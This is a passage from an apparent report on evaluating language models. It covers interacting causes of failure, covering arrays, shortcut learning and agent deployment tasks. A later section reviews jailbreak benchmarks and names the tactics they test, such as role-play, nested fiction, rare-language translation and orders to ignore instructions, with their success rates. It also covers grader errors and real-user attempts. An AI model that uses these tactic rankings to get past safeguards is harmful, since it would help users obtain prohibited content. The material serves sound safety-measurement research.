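A sample of natural inputs goes out of date as people find new uses for a system and facts change. The effect was small in the shopfront study, where using photographs from 2017 instead of 2019 raised the error rate by half a point, but chatbot use probably changes faster. Developers may also train on a published sample, deliberately or not, and later scores will then partly reflect memorization.

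Rare failures are the most serious gap. If a dangerous failure occurs once in a million conversations, a random sample of 100,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no example. A researcher would need about three million conversations for a 95% chance of finding one. But a system that handles 100 million conversations a day would produce about 100 such failures daily.

Natural data can also hide why a model succeeds. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognise collapsed lungs in medical images. Many of the images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis, and the model used the tube as a cue. If the test images come from the same source, the cue works there too and the model scores highly. But it may miss collapsed lungs in undiagnosed patients, who don't yet have a tube.

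Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular test sets have this defect, because they contain no change that would make a misleading cue fail. One warning sign is that models with higher standard accuracy also do better on the new data, as Taori and colleagues saw on ImageNetV2. The average can also hide exceptions to this pattern. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used test sets for groups of similar examples that break it. They found that in some sets, models with higher standard accuracy did worse on more than half of the examples.

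A failure in production traffic is hard to explain from the record alone. To find the cause, a researcher can correct one difficulty in the message at a time and rerun the message after each change, which turns a natural input into a set of single-cause tests.

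## What happens when causes of failure occur together

Some researchers favor writing test inputs that deliberately combine several causes, because a sample of traffic contains few examples of most combinations. If two causes each appear in 1% of messages and coincide only by chance, one message in 10,000 contains both, so a random sample of 100,000 messages contains about ten. That is too few to tell a 5% failure rate from a 20% one, but a researcher can write hundreds of inputs that contain both causes.

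The usual method is a *factorial design*, an experiment that tests causes both separately and in combination. With two causes, each question has four versions: one with neither cause, one with only A, one with only B, and one with both. Two single-cause tests cover the first three versions. The fourth measures the failure rate when both causes are present, which was unknown in the earlier A-and-B example.

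A full factorial design for ten causes would need all 1,024 combinations. A researcher who cares only about pairs can test the clean input, each of the ten causes alone and each of the 45 pairs, for a total of 56 versions. This is practical for most language models, but it doesn't test three causes at once.

### Six tests for ten causes

Software engineers have a similar problem with programs whose settings can combine in many ways. A testing tutorial from NIST (2019), the US standards agency, gives the example of ten effects that can each be on or off, which makes 1,024 possible combinations. When that is too many to test, engineers can use a *covering array*, a list of tests in which every combination of settings for any two factors appears at least once. Stronger arrays do the same for any three or more factors.

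Two causes have four combinations of settings, and ten causes form 45 pairs, so a covering array for pairs has to include 180 combinations. Six tests are enough, because each test covers one combination for all 45 pairs at the same time. With the causes labelled A to J, one such array is:

| Test | Causes present |
|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 3 | A, B, C, G, H, I |
| 4 | A, D, E, G, H, J |
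| 5 | B, D, F, G, I, J |
| 6 | C, E, F, H, I, J |

Every cause appears in three of the last five tests, and no two causes appear in the same three. Any two sets of three tests out of five must overlap, so each pair of causes occurs together at least once. Because the sets differ, each cause also occurs at least once without the other. Both are absent in Test 1. Covering every combination of three causes takes more tests, but LogiGear Magazine puts the number at only 13 for ten two-valued variables.

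A covering array can expose a failure with few tests, but it doesn't measure how much each cause or pair of causes contributes. If a model fails on test 3, any of six causes, or any group of them, could be responsible. *Orthogonal arrays*, in which every combination of settings appears equally often, make separate effects easier to estimate. However, as NIST notes, they are never smaller than covering arrays and don't exist for every set of factors.

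A conventional program usually fails every time it receives a faulty combination of settings, so one test per combination is enough. A language model may fail on only some of the questions that contain a cause, so a researcher has to run each row of the array on many questions. An input that combines six causes may also look unlike anything a real user would send. Covering arrays therefore seem most useful as a first search for unexpected breakdowns. A four-version test of each suspicious pair can then measure the interaction.

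### How many conditions a software fault needs

Testing pairs is sufficient only if most failures need no more than two conditions. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, give the example of a microwave oven that fails only when the power is on high and the timer is set to 20 minutes. That fault needs two conditions, so a test of either one alone would miss it. They collected evidence on how many conditions real faults need:

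| Software | Finding |
|---|---|
| Recalled medical devices (109 recalls) | Tests of all pairs could detect 97% of the flaws, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions |
| Mozilla browser and Apache server | One or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and none needed more than six |
| Planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 mission | Tests of all pairs detected over 80% of bugs in some components and only about half in others |

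Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) describe a medical-device fault that occurred only when four conditions were present together: the device had given a dose on demand, 31 days had passed, the pump's time was unchanged and the battery was in a particular state. A tester could check all of these conditions one or two at a time without seeing the failure.

Most failures involve one or two factors, and progressively fewer involve three or more, a pattern that NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls the *interaction rule*. NIST recommends testing combinations of four to six factors where strong assurance is needed, because its researchers have not seen a failure that required more than six.

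These figures probably make faults look somewhat simpler than they are. The medical study began with 342 recalls, but only 109 of the records had enough detail to count the conditions, and simple faults may be easier to document. People are also less likely to notice faults that need a rare combination of conditions. But some browser and server reports were ambiguous, and the researchers counted every condition that might have been necessary, which would make those faults look more complex. NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, a summary of six studies, describes the evidence as "certainly not conclusive".

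The interaction rule may not hold for language models at all. An oven timer is either set to 20 minutes or not, but a request can be more or less vague, and the chance of failure may rise gradually as it gets vaguer. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that combinatorial testing may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events. Long conversations and the work of agents both depend on such sequences. The rule is a good reason to test pairs of causes before larger groups, but it doesn't show that testing pairs is enough.

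### Two kinds of language error in one question

Liu and colleagues ran the four-version test on four language models: GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two much smaller ones, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B. They used three benchmarks with fixed answers: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HellaSwag (everyday reasoning). They also used three with open-ended answers: MT-Bench (conversation), IFEval (following instructions) and AlpacaFarm (which of two responses a grader prefers).

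One program rewrote each question in the style of someone learning English, for example by dropping articles or changing the word order. It had eight settings, each informed by a different first language. A second program added typos at one of three rates. For the combined version, Liu and colleagues rewrote the question first and then added the typos. Both kinds of error are synthetic, and the researchers don't present them as samples of how any group of people writes.

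For each model and benchmark, they compared the scores using

**interaction score = (loss from rewriting + loss from typos) − loss from both**

where each loss is the drop from the score on clean questions. A positive score means that the joint effect is subadditive, and a negative score means that it is superadditive.

On clean GSM8K questions, GPT-5.2 answered 96.8% correctly. Its accuracy was 71.7% after Arabic-informed rewriting, 91.0% with typos at the most severe rate, and 64.6% with both. It therefore lost 25.1 points to rewriting, 5.8 to typos and 32.2 to the combination. The separate losses add up to 30.9, so the interaction score is −1.3. Someone who knew only the single-cause results could have added the losses and predicted 65.9% accuracy, very close to the actual 64.6%.

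The same calculation for all four models, again with Arabic-informed rewriting and severe typos, gives these losses in percentage points:

| Model | Rewriting | Typos | Sum | Both together | Interaction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.1 | 5.8 | 30.9 | 32.2 | −1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9 | 6.6 | 32.5 | 33.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.0 | 19.1 | 46.1 | 43.2 | +2.9 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 22.4 | 18.8 | 41.2 | 39.7 | +1.5 |

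Adding the separate losses predicted the joint loss less well on other benchmarks. On MMLU, the joint loss was smaller than the sum on average, but nearly all of that difference came from LLaMA-3-8B, whose joint loss was about 11 points smaller. The other three models were within about 1.3 points of the sum. On HellaSwag and IFEval, the joint loss averaged about one point less than the sum. On AlpacaFarm, it was one to three points greater than the sum for all four models. On MT-Bench, which has a five-point scale, the joint loss was 0.15 larger than the sum for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.12 smaller for Qwen2.5-7B.

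Some subadditivity occurs because models can get answers right by guessing. MMLU questions have four answer choices, so a model that guesses still gets about 25% right. Suppose a model scores 65% on clean questions, and one cause on its own lowers its score to 40% while another on its own lowers it to 35%. Adding the two losses gives 55 points, which would leave a score of 10%, but a model reduced to guessing would score about 25%. The interaction score can't show why two effects fail to add, so Liu and colleagues treat it as descriptive.

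### When the edits damage the question

Many of the rewritten questions were no longer the same task. Members of the research team compared a sample of altered questions with the originals to check whether each kept its meaning and all the necessary information. With rewriting alone, only 60% to 73% of questions did, depending on the setting. With typos alone, 88% did at the lowest typo rate and 63% at the highest.

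Part of GPT-5.2's 25-point drop therefore probably comes from questions that were missing a number or had changed meaning. A model may answer such a question sensibly and still get no credit, because only the original answer is scored as correct. The model did score that much lower on these inputs, but the drop overstates its difficulty with non-standard English.

The damage can also distort the interaction score. Suppose rewriting and typos each ruin 30% of questions, independently of each other. Together they ruin 51% rather than 60%, because 9% of questions are ruined by both. A model that answered every intact question correctly and every ruined one wrongly would lose 30 points under each change alone and 51 under both. Its interaction score would be +9, which looks like subadditivity in the model but comes entirely from the test questions.

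The team checked some combined inputs and found the task intact in 71% of those with severe typos. The check on rewriting alone used different questions, so comparing the two figures wouldn't show how much damage the typos added. A better test would keep only the questions that remain answerable in all four versions, as Liu and colleagues suggest for future work.

Grading errors are a further problem for MT-Bench and AlpacaFarm, which use a language model as the grader. In a small check on MT-Bench, the model scored responses 0.37 points higher than people did when the input was clean and 0.32 points lower when typos were the input's only flaw. These differences are uncertain, with 24 responses in each condition, but they are larger than any average interaction on that benchmark. Grading errors that differ between conditions could therefore create an apparent interaction or hide a real one.

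The mathematics results are the clearest because the answers are numbers, which can be marked without judgement. They suggest that adding the separate losses is a reasonable first guess for these two kinds of error. The combined test is still needed, because addition was wrong by 11 points for LLaMA-3-8B on MMLU. Liu and colleagues ask anyone making claims about mixed errors to test the relevant combinations or state that they haven't.

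### Worse than either alone

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) makes small changes to benchmark questions that should not affect the correct answer. These include typos, split words, extra spaces, and rows of quotation marks before and after the prompt. Most of the experiments use one edit at a time. A single edit changed the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases, so rankings on clean questions may not hold for messy ones.

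One case study applied the edits in pairs to a small model, Qwen3-8B, and tested it on MMLU. Pairs usually lowered accuracy more than single edits did, with drops of up to about 45%. The second edit rarely offset the harm from the first.

The order of the edits also mattered. A likely reason is that the second edit works on text that the first has already changed. Adding typos and then splitting words produces a different question than doing the reverse. A test that always applies the edits in one order, as Liu and colleagues' test did, therefore covers only some of the inputs in which both causes are present.

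There is less concern here than in the rewriting study that the edits damaged the task. GPT-5 examined 2,400 questions with the riskiest kinds of edit and judged that 99.8% kept all the information needed for the original answer. Human experts agreed with it in 94% of the cases they also examined. This check covered only questions with a single kind of edit, so it doesn't show that pairs of edits were equally harmless.

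A combination of causes can do more harm than either cause alone and still be subadditive. If one cause lowers accuracy by 10 points, another by 8 and both together by 14, the combined effect is larger than either separate effect but 4 points smaller than their sum. Romanou and colleagues report that the worst pairs of edits did far more harm than individual edits, so some pairs may well be superadditive. Confirming this would require comparing each pair's effect with the sum of its two separate effects.

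As in the A-and-B example, whether the joint effect is larger than expected also depends on the scale. GPT-5.2's error rate on GSM8K was 3.2% on clean questions, 28.3% after Arabic-informed rewriting, 9.0% with severe typos and 35.4% with both. Measured as differences, the joint effect is slightly superadditive, or larger than the sum of the separate effects. Measured as ratios, rewriting multiplies the error rate by about 8.8 and typos by about 2.8. If those effects multiplied, the model would fail on about 80% of questions with both, more than twice the actual rate.

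### When one cue compensates for another

Interactions can be much larger when a model has several ways to reach the right answer, because if only one is misleading, the others may compensate. The UrbanCars experiment in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) shows what happens when two are misleading at once.

Researchers trained an image classifier to label cars as urban types, such as sedans, or country types, such as pickup trucks. They pasted each car onto a background and placed another object beside it. In the training images, 95% of urban cars had an urban background, such as an alley, and 95% had an urban object, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars usually had country backgrounds and objects, such as a forest road and a cow. The classifier could therefore do well by using either the background or the object as a shortcut instead of the car itself.

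Li and colleagues first measured accuracy on images with the same mix of cues as the training set. They then measured three gaps, each the drop from that accuracy under a different condition:

- the background gap, when only the background is misleading;
- the object gap, when only the object is misleading;
- the joint gap, when both are misleading.

With standard training, the classifier scored 97.6% on the ordinary mix. A misleading background lowered accuracy by 15.3 points, and a misleading object lowered it by 11.2. Together they lowered it by 69.2 points, to 28.4%. If the separate effects had simply added, accuracy would have been about 71%. Guessing would have given 50%, so the classifier was following the surroundings even when they contradicted the car.

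The classifier gets most images with two misleading cues wrong, but an ordinary sample would hardly reveal this. Only one training image in 400 had two such cues. If these images were equally rare in real use, they would add less than 0.2 percentage points to the overall failure rate.

### Repairing one shortcut and strengthening another

Li and colleagues then tried methods that train a classifier to ignore a shortcut. Some of these methods require a label for the shortcut in each training image, such as whether the background is urban or country. The table shows the results for one of them, DI, with labels for one shortcut or for both. Each gap is a loss of accuracy in percentage points, so a negative number means accuracy rose.

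| Training | Accuracy on the ordinary mix | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| DI with background labels | 94.7% | −2.2 | 27.0 | 25.2 |
| DI with object labels | 94.2% | 36.1 | −2.8 | 35.8 |
| DI with both sets of labels | 89.0% | 2.2 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

When the classifier learned to ignore the background, misleading backgrounds no longer hurt its performance, but the object gap more than doubled. When it learned to ignore the object instead, the background gap more than doubled. A developer who reran only the test for the repaired shortcut would have concluded that the repair worked perfectly. The joint gap shrank in both cases, so both repairs helped with the worst images.

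Something similar happened with shortcuts that nobody had added deliberately. In ImageNet, many training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, and classifiers learned to treat the watermark as a sign of a carton. Adding a similar watermark to ordinary test images lowered one model's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. A training method that made a model less dependent on texture also made it somewhat more dependent on watermarks and backgrounds. The changes were much smaller than in UrbanCars, but every existing repair method the researchers tried on ImageNet increased reliance on at least one shortcut.

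The researchers had more success with their own method, which trains a separate final layer of the classifier for each known shortcut and combines the results. On UrbanCars, it reduced the gaps to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points while keeping accuracy on the ordinary mix at 96.7%. The method works only for shortcuts the developer already knows about.

### Alavi's theory

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, offers a mathematical explanation of these trade-offs. The theory describes a simple linear classifier that adds up evidence from a *core* feature, such as the car itself, and from one or more shortcuts. Each feature has a strength. A helpful shortcut adds its strength to the total and a misleading one subtracts it:

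**margin = core strength + helpful shortcuts − misleading shortcuts**

The answer is right if the margin is above zero. A shortcut that the classifier has learned to ignore drops out of the sum.

In one version of the theory, a feature's strength is the logarithm of the odds that it pointed to the right answer in training. A feature with a strength of 1 was right about 73% of the time, and one with a strength of 1.5 was right about 82% of the time.

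Suppose the core has a strength of 1 and the two shortcuts have strengths of 1.5 and 1. When the first shortcut is misleading and the second is helpful, the margin is 1 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.5, so the answer is right. Training the classifier to ignore the second shortcut lowers the margin to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and makes the answer wrong, because the second shortcut no longer helps the core outweigh the first.

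| Which shortcuts are misleading | Margin before any repair | Margin after removing the second shortcut | Margin after removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Only the first | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Only the second | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Both | −1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The worst case still improves. When both shortcuts are misleading, the repair raises the margin from −1.5 to −0.5, though the answer is still wrong. Alavi proves that, in this model, removing a shortcut never lowers accuracy on the worst group, even though it can harm other groups. The classifier is right in every case once the core is stronger than all the remaining shortcuts combined. Here that requires removing both shortcuts, since removing only the first would leave the core and the second shortcut equally strong.

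The table also shows how two causes that look harmless can interact. Before any repair, the classifier gives the right answer when only one shortcut is misleading, so it passes both single-cause tests, but it fails when both are misleading. The effects on the margin add exactly. The interaction appears only when a researcher counts right and wrong answers, because an answer stays right until the margin falls below zero.

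### Testing the theory

Real image classifiers aren't linear, so Alavi checked the predictions on deep networks. In one experiment, a network learned to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four artificial shortcuts, including a coloured tint and a border. Alavi trained a version to ignore each possible set of shortcuts and compared the versions' accuracy on every combination of helpful and misleading shortcuts. Of 512 comparisons between a version and one that ignored one more shortcut, 72.5% showed a significant change in accuracy, and 97.6% of those changes were in the predicted direction. When the additional ignored shortcut had been helpful and another was still misleading, accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average.

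A second experiment used photographs of birds that Alavi had placed on land or water backgrounds, some with a watermark. Training the network to ignore the background raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%. But on images where only the watermark was misleading, accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. When the network learned to ignore both the background and the watermark, accuracy on the worst group reached 98.2%.

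In the experiment with cats and dogs, when a network already ignored one shortcut, removing another lowered accuracy by 8.5 points on images where only the first was misleading. The prediction was that accuracy on these images would not change. Alavi attributes the drop to pictures in which the animal was hard to classify and the network had answered correctly because of the remaining shortcuts.

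In a version with eight shortcuts, changing one of them rarely altered the network's answer because the other seven outweighed it. In three of five runs, checking for changed answers revealed none of the shortcuts, although the network relied on them heavily. Measuring changes in the margin revealed all eight. Passing every single-cause test is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle several misleading cues at once, especially if the researcher records only whether each answer is right. Recording the model's confidence as well may reveal a cause that hasn't yet produced an error.

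These experiments use classifiers and shortcuts that researchers chose for the purpose, so they don't show how often language models have the same weakness. CheckList's film reviews may be a comparable case in text, because other clues in the reviews probably hid the models' weakness with negation. By contrast, rewriting mathematics questions and adding typos to them had nearly additive effects. Causes seem more likely to interact strongly when each disables a different route to the same answer.

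### Failures that pile up in agent tasks

Agents often encounter several problems within one task. In *DeployBench*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave agents a research paper, its code and a newly installed computer, and asked them to get the software working. A hidden test then ran one of the paper's experiments. Five models each attempted 51 tasks, and 181 of the 255 attempts failed.

A language model examined each failed attempt, and the researchers sorted its findings into five patterns:

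- missing or incompatible software packages;
- faulty setup of the graphics processor (GPU);
- failure to compile part of the program;
- missing or misplaced files;
- problems with the operating system or a virtual machine.

One task from 2014 combined the wrong version of a software library, a missing GPU toolkit and an outdated version of another package.

The 19 tasks that all five models failed had an average of 3.53 patterns each. Another 31 tasks, on which at least one model succeeded and at least one failed, averaged 2.58. Sixteen of the 19 had three or more patterns, compared with 13 of the 31. This is good evidence that several problems often occur in the same task, but it doesn't show that they interact.

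Part of the difference comes from how Wang and colleagues counted patterns. They counted a pattern for a task if it appeared in any failed attempt at that task. The 19 hardest tasks had more chances to show a pattern because each had five failed attempts, while the other 31 had 2.8 on average. A task could also be counted as having three patterns if each came from a different model, even if no single attempt had more than one.

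The patterns also describe what went wrong rather than features that were present from the start. An agent may create a problem itself, for instance by installing the wrong package, which may lead to a second failure later. Even if every pattern were a separate cause, tasks with more causes would fail more often without any interaction, because the separate effects would add up. To find an interaction, researchers would need four versions of the same task: one with the packages already working, one with the GPU already working, one with both and one with neither.

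## Jailbreaks: benchmark attacks and attempts by real users

The causes of failure discussed so far mostly get into an input by accident, but in a jailbreak the user adds one on purpose. Anthropic defines jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. For example, a user might put a prohibited request inside a role-play because the model would refuse it if asked directly.

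### What an attack success rate measures

A jailbreak benchmark consists of a fixed list of prohibited requests, a set of attacks that rewrite each request, and a grader that decides whether the model's answer counts as a success for the attacker. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts the grader counts as successes. Many researchers also send each request unaltered. Both versions ask for the same thing, so the benchmark is then a single-cause test with the attack as the cause.

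Like other single-cause results, the attack success rate is conditional: it gives the chance of success once somebody has chosen a particular attack and tried it. Prevalence also depends on how often people try:

**prevalence of successful jailbreaks = share of conversations with an attempt × share of those attempts that succeed**

If 0.3% of conversations contain a jailbreak attempt and 20% of attempts succeed, then 0.06% of conversations, or about one in 1,700, contain a successful jailbreak. For this to hold, the 20% must be an average over the attacks people really use, weighted by how often they use each one, whereas a benchmark's success rate depends on the mix of attacks its designers chose.

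Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that an attack success rate has a clear meaning only if researchers state the attacker's goals, the definition of success and the conditions of the attack. Some published rates don't meet the first requirement, because the test requests include some that aren't clearly prohibited. One set of 160 supposedly prohibited requests included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activity, one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. When a model answers an allowed request, the success rate rises even though the model did nothing wrong.

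### How the grader changes the ranking

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using the same 50 requests throughout. They compared three graders:

- a keyword check, which counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success;
- a classifier trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers;
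- a larger language model, which scores whether the answer refuses and how specific and convincing it is.

The table gives the success rates for four of the attacks, averaged over the three models.

| Attack | Keyword check | Classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Repeated rewording by another model | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
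| Nested fiction | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| *Average of all eight attacks* | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation ranked first of the eight attacks with the first two graders and last with the third. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final answers from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Those answers contain no refusal, but they don't help an attacker. The language model wasn't always the strictest grader, since it counted many successes for nested fiction where the classifier counted none. The study has no independent human labels, so it can't show which of those two was right.

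The ranking of the models varied less across the three graders than the ranking of the attacks did. With every grader, Vicuna failed most often on average and Llama 2 least often. This agreement is only weak evidence that the ranking is sound, because the graders judged answers from the same runs.

Studies with human labels confirm that graders make large errors. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), a classifier built for the task caught 97.4% of the harmful answers in a set of 596, while three general-purpose language models used as graders caught between 6% and 65%.

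*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated graders with 6,642 human labels and finds them only slightly more accurate than chance. The researchers labelled only answers that another automated grader had already flagged as harmful. The graders would probably do better on a full set of answers, which would include plain refusals that are easy to judge. But the flagged answers are the ones counted as successes in an attack success rate. On one small model, the attack with the highest apparent success rate had the lowest once the researchers accounted for false alarms.

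### One attempt or a hundred

The number of attempts matters as much as the grader. Benchmarks often count a request as a success if any of several answers to it succeeds. If each answer has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K answers is

**1 − (1 − p)^K**

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31%. The first score used the best of 392 answers to each request, and the second used a single answer. If each answer had a 1% chance of success, at least one of the 392 would succeed 98% of the time.

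Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna by changing these allowances. A rewording attack that could generate up to 25 answers per request scored 64%, while nested fiction scored 32% with a single answer. With a limit of five answers each, rewording fell to 16% and nested fiction rose to 66%. The change also cut the rewording attack's starting points from five to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

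In another experiment, the researchers used no jailbreak. When Llama 2 answered each of the 50 requests once, the success rate was zero with all three graders. The researchers then collected 100 answers to each unchanged request. The success rate rose to 100% with the keyword check, because every request had at least one answer without a refusal phrase. It was 80% with the classifier and 50% with the language model. Some of the supposed successes were incoherent text that repeated words from the request.

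More answers also give a grader more chances to make a mistake. If a grader wrongly flags just 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, it will count 63% of requests as successes after 100 harmless answers each. The remaining 50% is probably not all error, because one researcher who read the answers put the rate at about 42%, using informal criteria. A single refusal is therefore poor evidence that a model will refuse the same request every time.

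Chouldechova and colleagues got a similar result with the set of 160 requests. They asked another copy of Llama 2 each unaltered request 50 times and got a success rate of 83%. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on that model. The two studies used different graders, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of an elaborate attack's apparent success may come from the number of tries.

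### How MLCommons selects its attacks

MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, tested eight open-weight models with 264 requests, 24 in each of 11 categories of harm (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, 2026).

They started with about 12,000 existing test prompts and ran them on 12 models. They kept a prompt only if at least two models gave unsafe answers, then took the 75 in each category that the most models handled safely. Two reviewers picked the final 24, favouring short and clear requests. Models usually refuse these requests but not always, so an attack can raise the failure rate. The failure rate without an attack also depends on how the prompts were selected.

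The attacks come from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and include at least one from each of eight categories. Maple and colleagues tried each attack with a range of documented settings on about 15 separate requests and three models. People and language models judged the answers, and the researchers kept the settings with the highest success rates. If a rewritten prompt was invalid or incomplete, they replaced it with one from another attack in the same category. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but most users who try an attack won't have tuned it first.

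Even with tuning, Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some published success rates. One reason they give is that some researchers count any answer that isn't an explicit refusal as a success, while others require an answer that fulfils the harmful purpose. They add that the original models may have been easier to attack than newer ones, and that an attack optimised against one model may not work on others.

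The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack. Role-play and templates did best, at 35.7%, and attacks that put the request in a structured format reached 32.8%. Encoding, direct orders to ignore the rules, and small changes to the text all fell between 12.0% and 14.9%. (The researchers left out one of the 12 attacks because the grader couldn't assess it properly.)

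Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. These models may have recognised the attack or failed to understand the disguised request. The grader may also have failed to understand a disguised answer.

Under attack, harms that models handled well in plain requests were not much safer than other harms. The rate of unsafe answers rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime but fell from 20.31% to 17.67% for sexual content. Maple and colleagues suggest that attacks have more effect in the categories that models normally refuse most, because there are more refusals to overcome. The rates would also become more similar if the grader wrongly flagged a similar share of attacked answers in every category.

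The grader's errors are hard to allow for here. On a set of human-labelled answers, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula that connects such errors to the measured rate:

**measured rate = share of unsafe answers caught × true rate + share of safe answers flagged × (1 − true rate)**

With those error rates, a model that never gave an unsafe answer would still have a measured rate of 37.9%. The benchmark's overall rate is 18.65%, so the grader can't have made errors at those rates in the main run. The labelled set used different requests and a different group of models, and may have contained more borderline answers. Correcting a measured rate (explained in a later section) requires error rates measured on the same kind of answers.

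### Attempts by real users

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) combined 2.2 million conversations from six public collections. About 90% came from WildChat and LMSYS, two collections of chats with the general public. The other collections included conversations from a site where people shared their ChatGPT chats and from two contests at the DEF CON hacker conference in which participants tried to make models misbehave.

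Creo and colleagues measured the complexity of a sample of 103,981 conversations, including message length, variety of vocabulary, compressibility, readability, and how well a small language model could predict the text. Of 36 comparisons between types of conversation, 33 showed negligible differences. The largest difference was in message length. A random user message from the apparent successful jailbreaks would be longer than one from the ordinary conversations about 60% of the time.

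The finding depends on an unusual definition of a jailbreak. Creo and colleagues used software to score messages for toxic language. They counted a jailbreak as successful if both the user and the assistant scored above 0.5, and as failed if only the user did. They chose this definition because a user's intent is hard to tell from a transcript. But an exchange of insults can count as a successful jailbreak, and a polite request for weapon instructions may count as ordinary conversation. The ordinary group may therefore include skilled attackers who disguise their requests, which would make it look more like the jailbreak group.

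For the same reason, the 36,288 "successful jailbreaks", about 1.6% of the conversations, don't measure how common successful jailbreaks are. Creo and colleagues read a sample from the contests and the sharing site and found that most of those conversations weren't jailbreak attempts.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) took about 19,700 user prompts from WildChat, all from 2023, and generated a new answer to each with a model called Mistral. They then read the roughly 1,200 prompts whose answers a filter flagged as toxic and found 54 jailbreaks, about 0.27% of the full sample. The true number in the sample could be higher, because they didn't read the prompts whose answers weren't flagged. The study doesn't show how many of the 54 worked in the original conversations, and the rate for current products may be very different.

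Developers can measure more, but the figures they publish may not show how often users attempt jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a study of a system that blocks jailbreaks, reports the number of serious weaknesses found per thousand queries from hired or volunteer testers. It also reports the share of production traffic that the system refused in its first week. Neither figure is the share of traffic that contains jailbreak attempts, because the first covers only testers' queries and the second can include harmless requests and miss attacks that got through.

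Collections of attempts are more useful for learning what people try. Shen and colleagues built an early one, JailbreakHub, from forums and prompt-sharing sites in 2022 and 2023. Piet and colleagues checked 2,674 of its prompts and found that only about a third were general-purpose jailbreaks, which work with many different requests. More than 1,000 were role-play stories written for a single purpose.

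Popular attempts may use several tactics at once. The top prompt on one jailbreak-sharing site in June 2023 combined an order to ignore earlier instructions with a role for the model to play and a false backstory. MLCommons labels each attack only by its main mechanism, so its results can't show whether such tactics interact. To find out, researchers would need to test the tactics separately and together, as in the four-version tests described earlier.

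The mix of tactics also affects the average success rate. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analyses a contest with recruited participants, in which 51.0% of the adversarial conversations used impersonation or fiction. If half of real attempts used role-play and succeeded at the MLCommons rate of 35.7%, and the rest succeeded 14% of the time, the average would be about 25%, rather than the benchmark's 18.65%.

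### Which findings carry over

There is strong evidence that jailbreaks work on deployed systems. Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, report that investigators from the US Government Accountability Office bypassed the safeguards of four major AI platforms and obtained plans for attacking an electrical grid and building an explosive. The investigators were testing the products, so this shows what a user could do but not how many users do it.

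Piet and colleagues built a detector that tests whether the wording of a suspicious message causes a model to answer a prohibited request. It separates the request from the wording around it, then puts ten other prohibited requests into the same wording. The model refuses these requests when someone asks them plainly, so if it now answers many of them, the wording is responsible. This turns a collected attempt into a set of matched pairs, each consisting of one request with and without the wording. The detector caught about 96% of the jailbreaks that had drawn harmful answers, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. However, most of those jailbreaks came from websites, the researchers had added the prohibited requests themselves, and they ran the test on Mistral rather than on a deployed product.

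Rankings of attacks have weaker support. Encoding had the lowest success rate in the contest, at 9.4%, and was also in the bottom group for MLCommons. But the contest's most successful tactic was labeled data poisoning, at 17.2%, and the two studies used different graders and models. Anyone who relies on a ranking should at least check that it holds with a different grader and when each attack gets the same number of attempts.

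These benchmarks cannot be used to estimate the failure rate in deployment, because none of them measures how often people make each kind of attempt. The section on forecasting describes a different approach that predicts rates of prohibited content from selected difficult prompts.

### Attackers search for the weakest point

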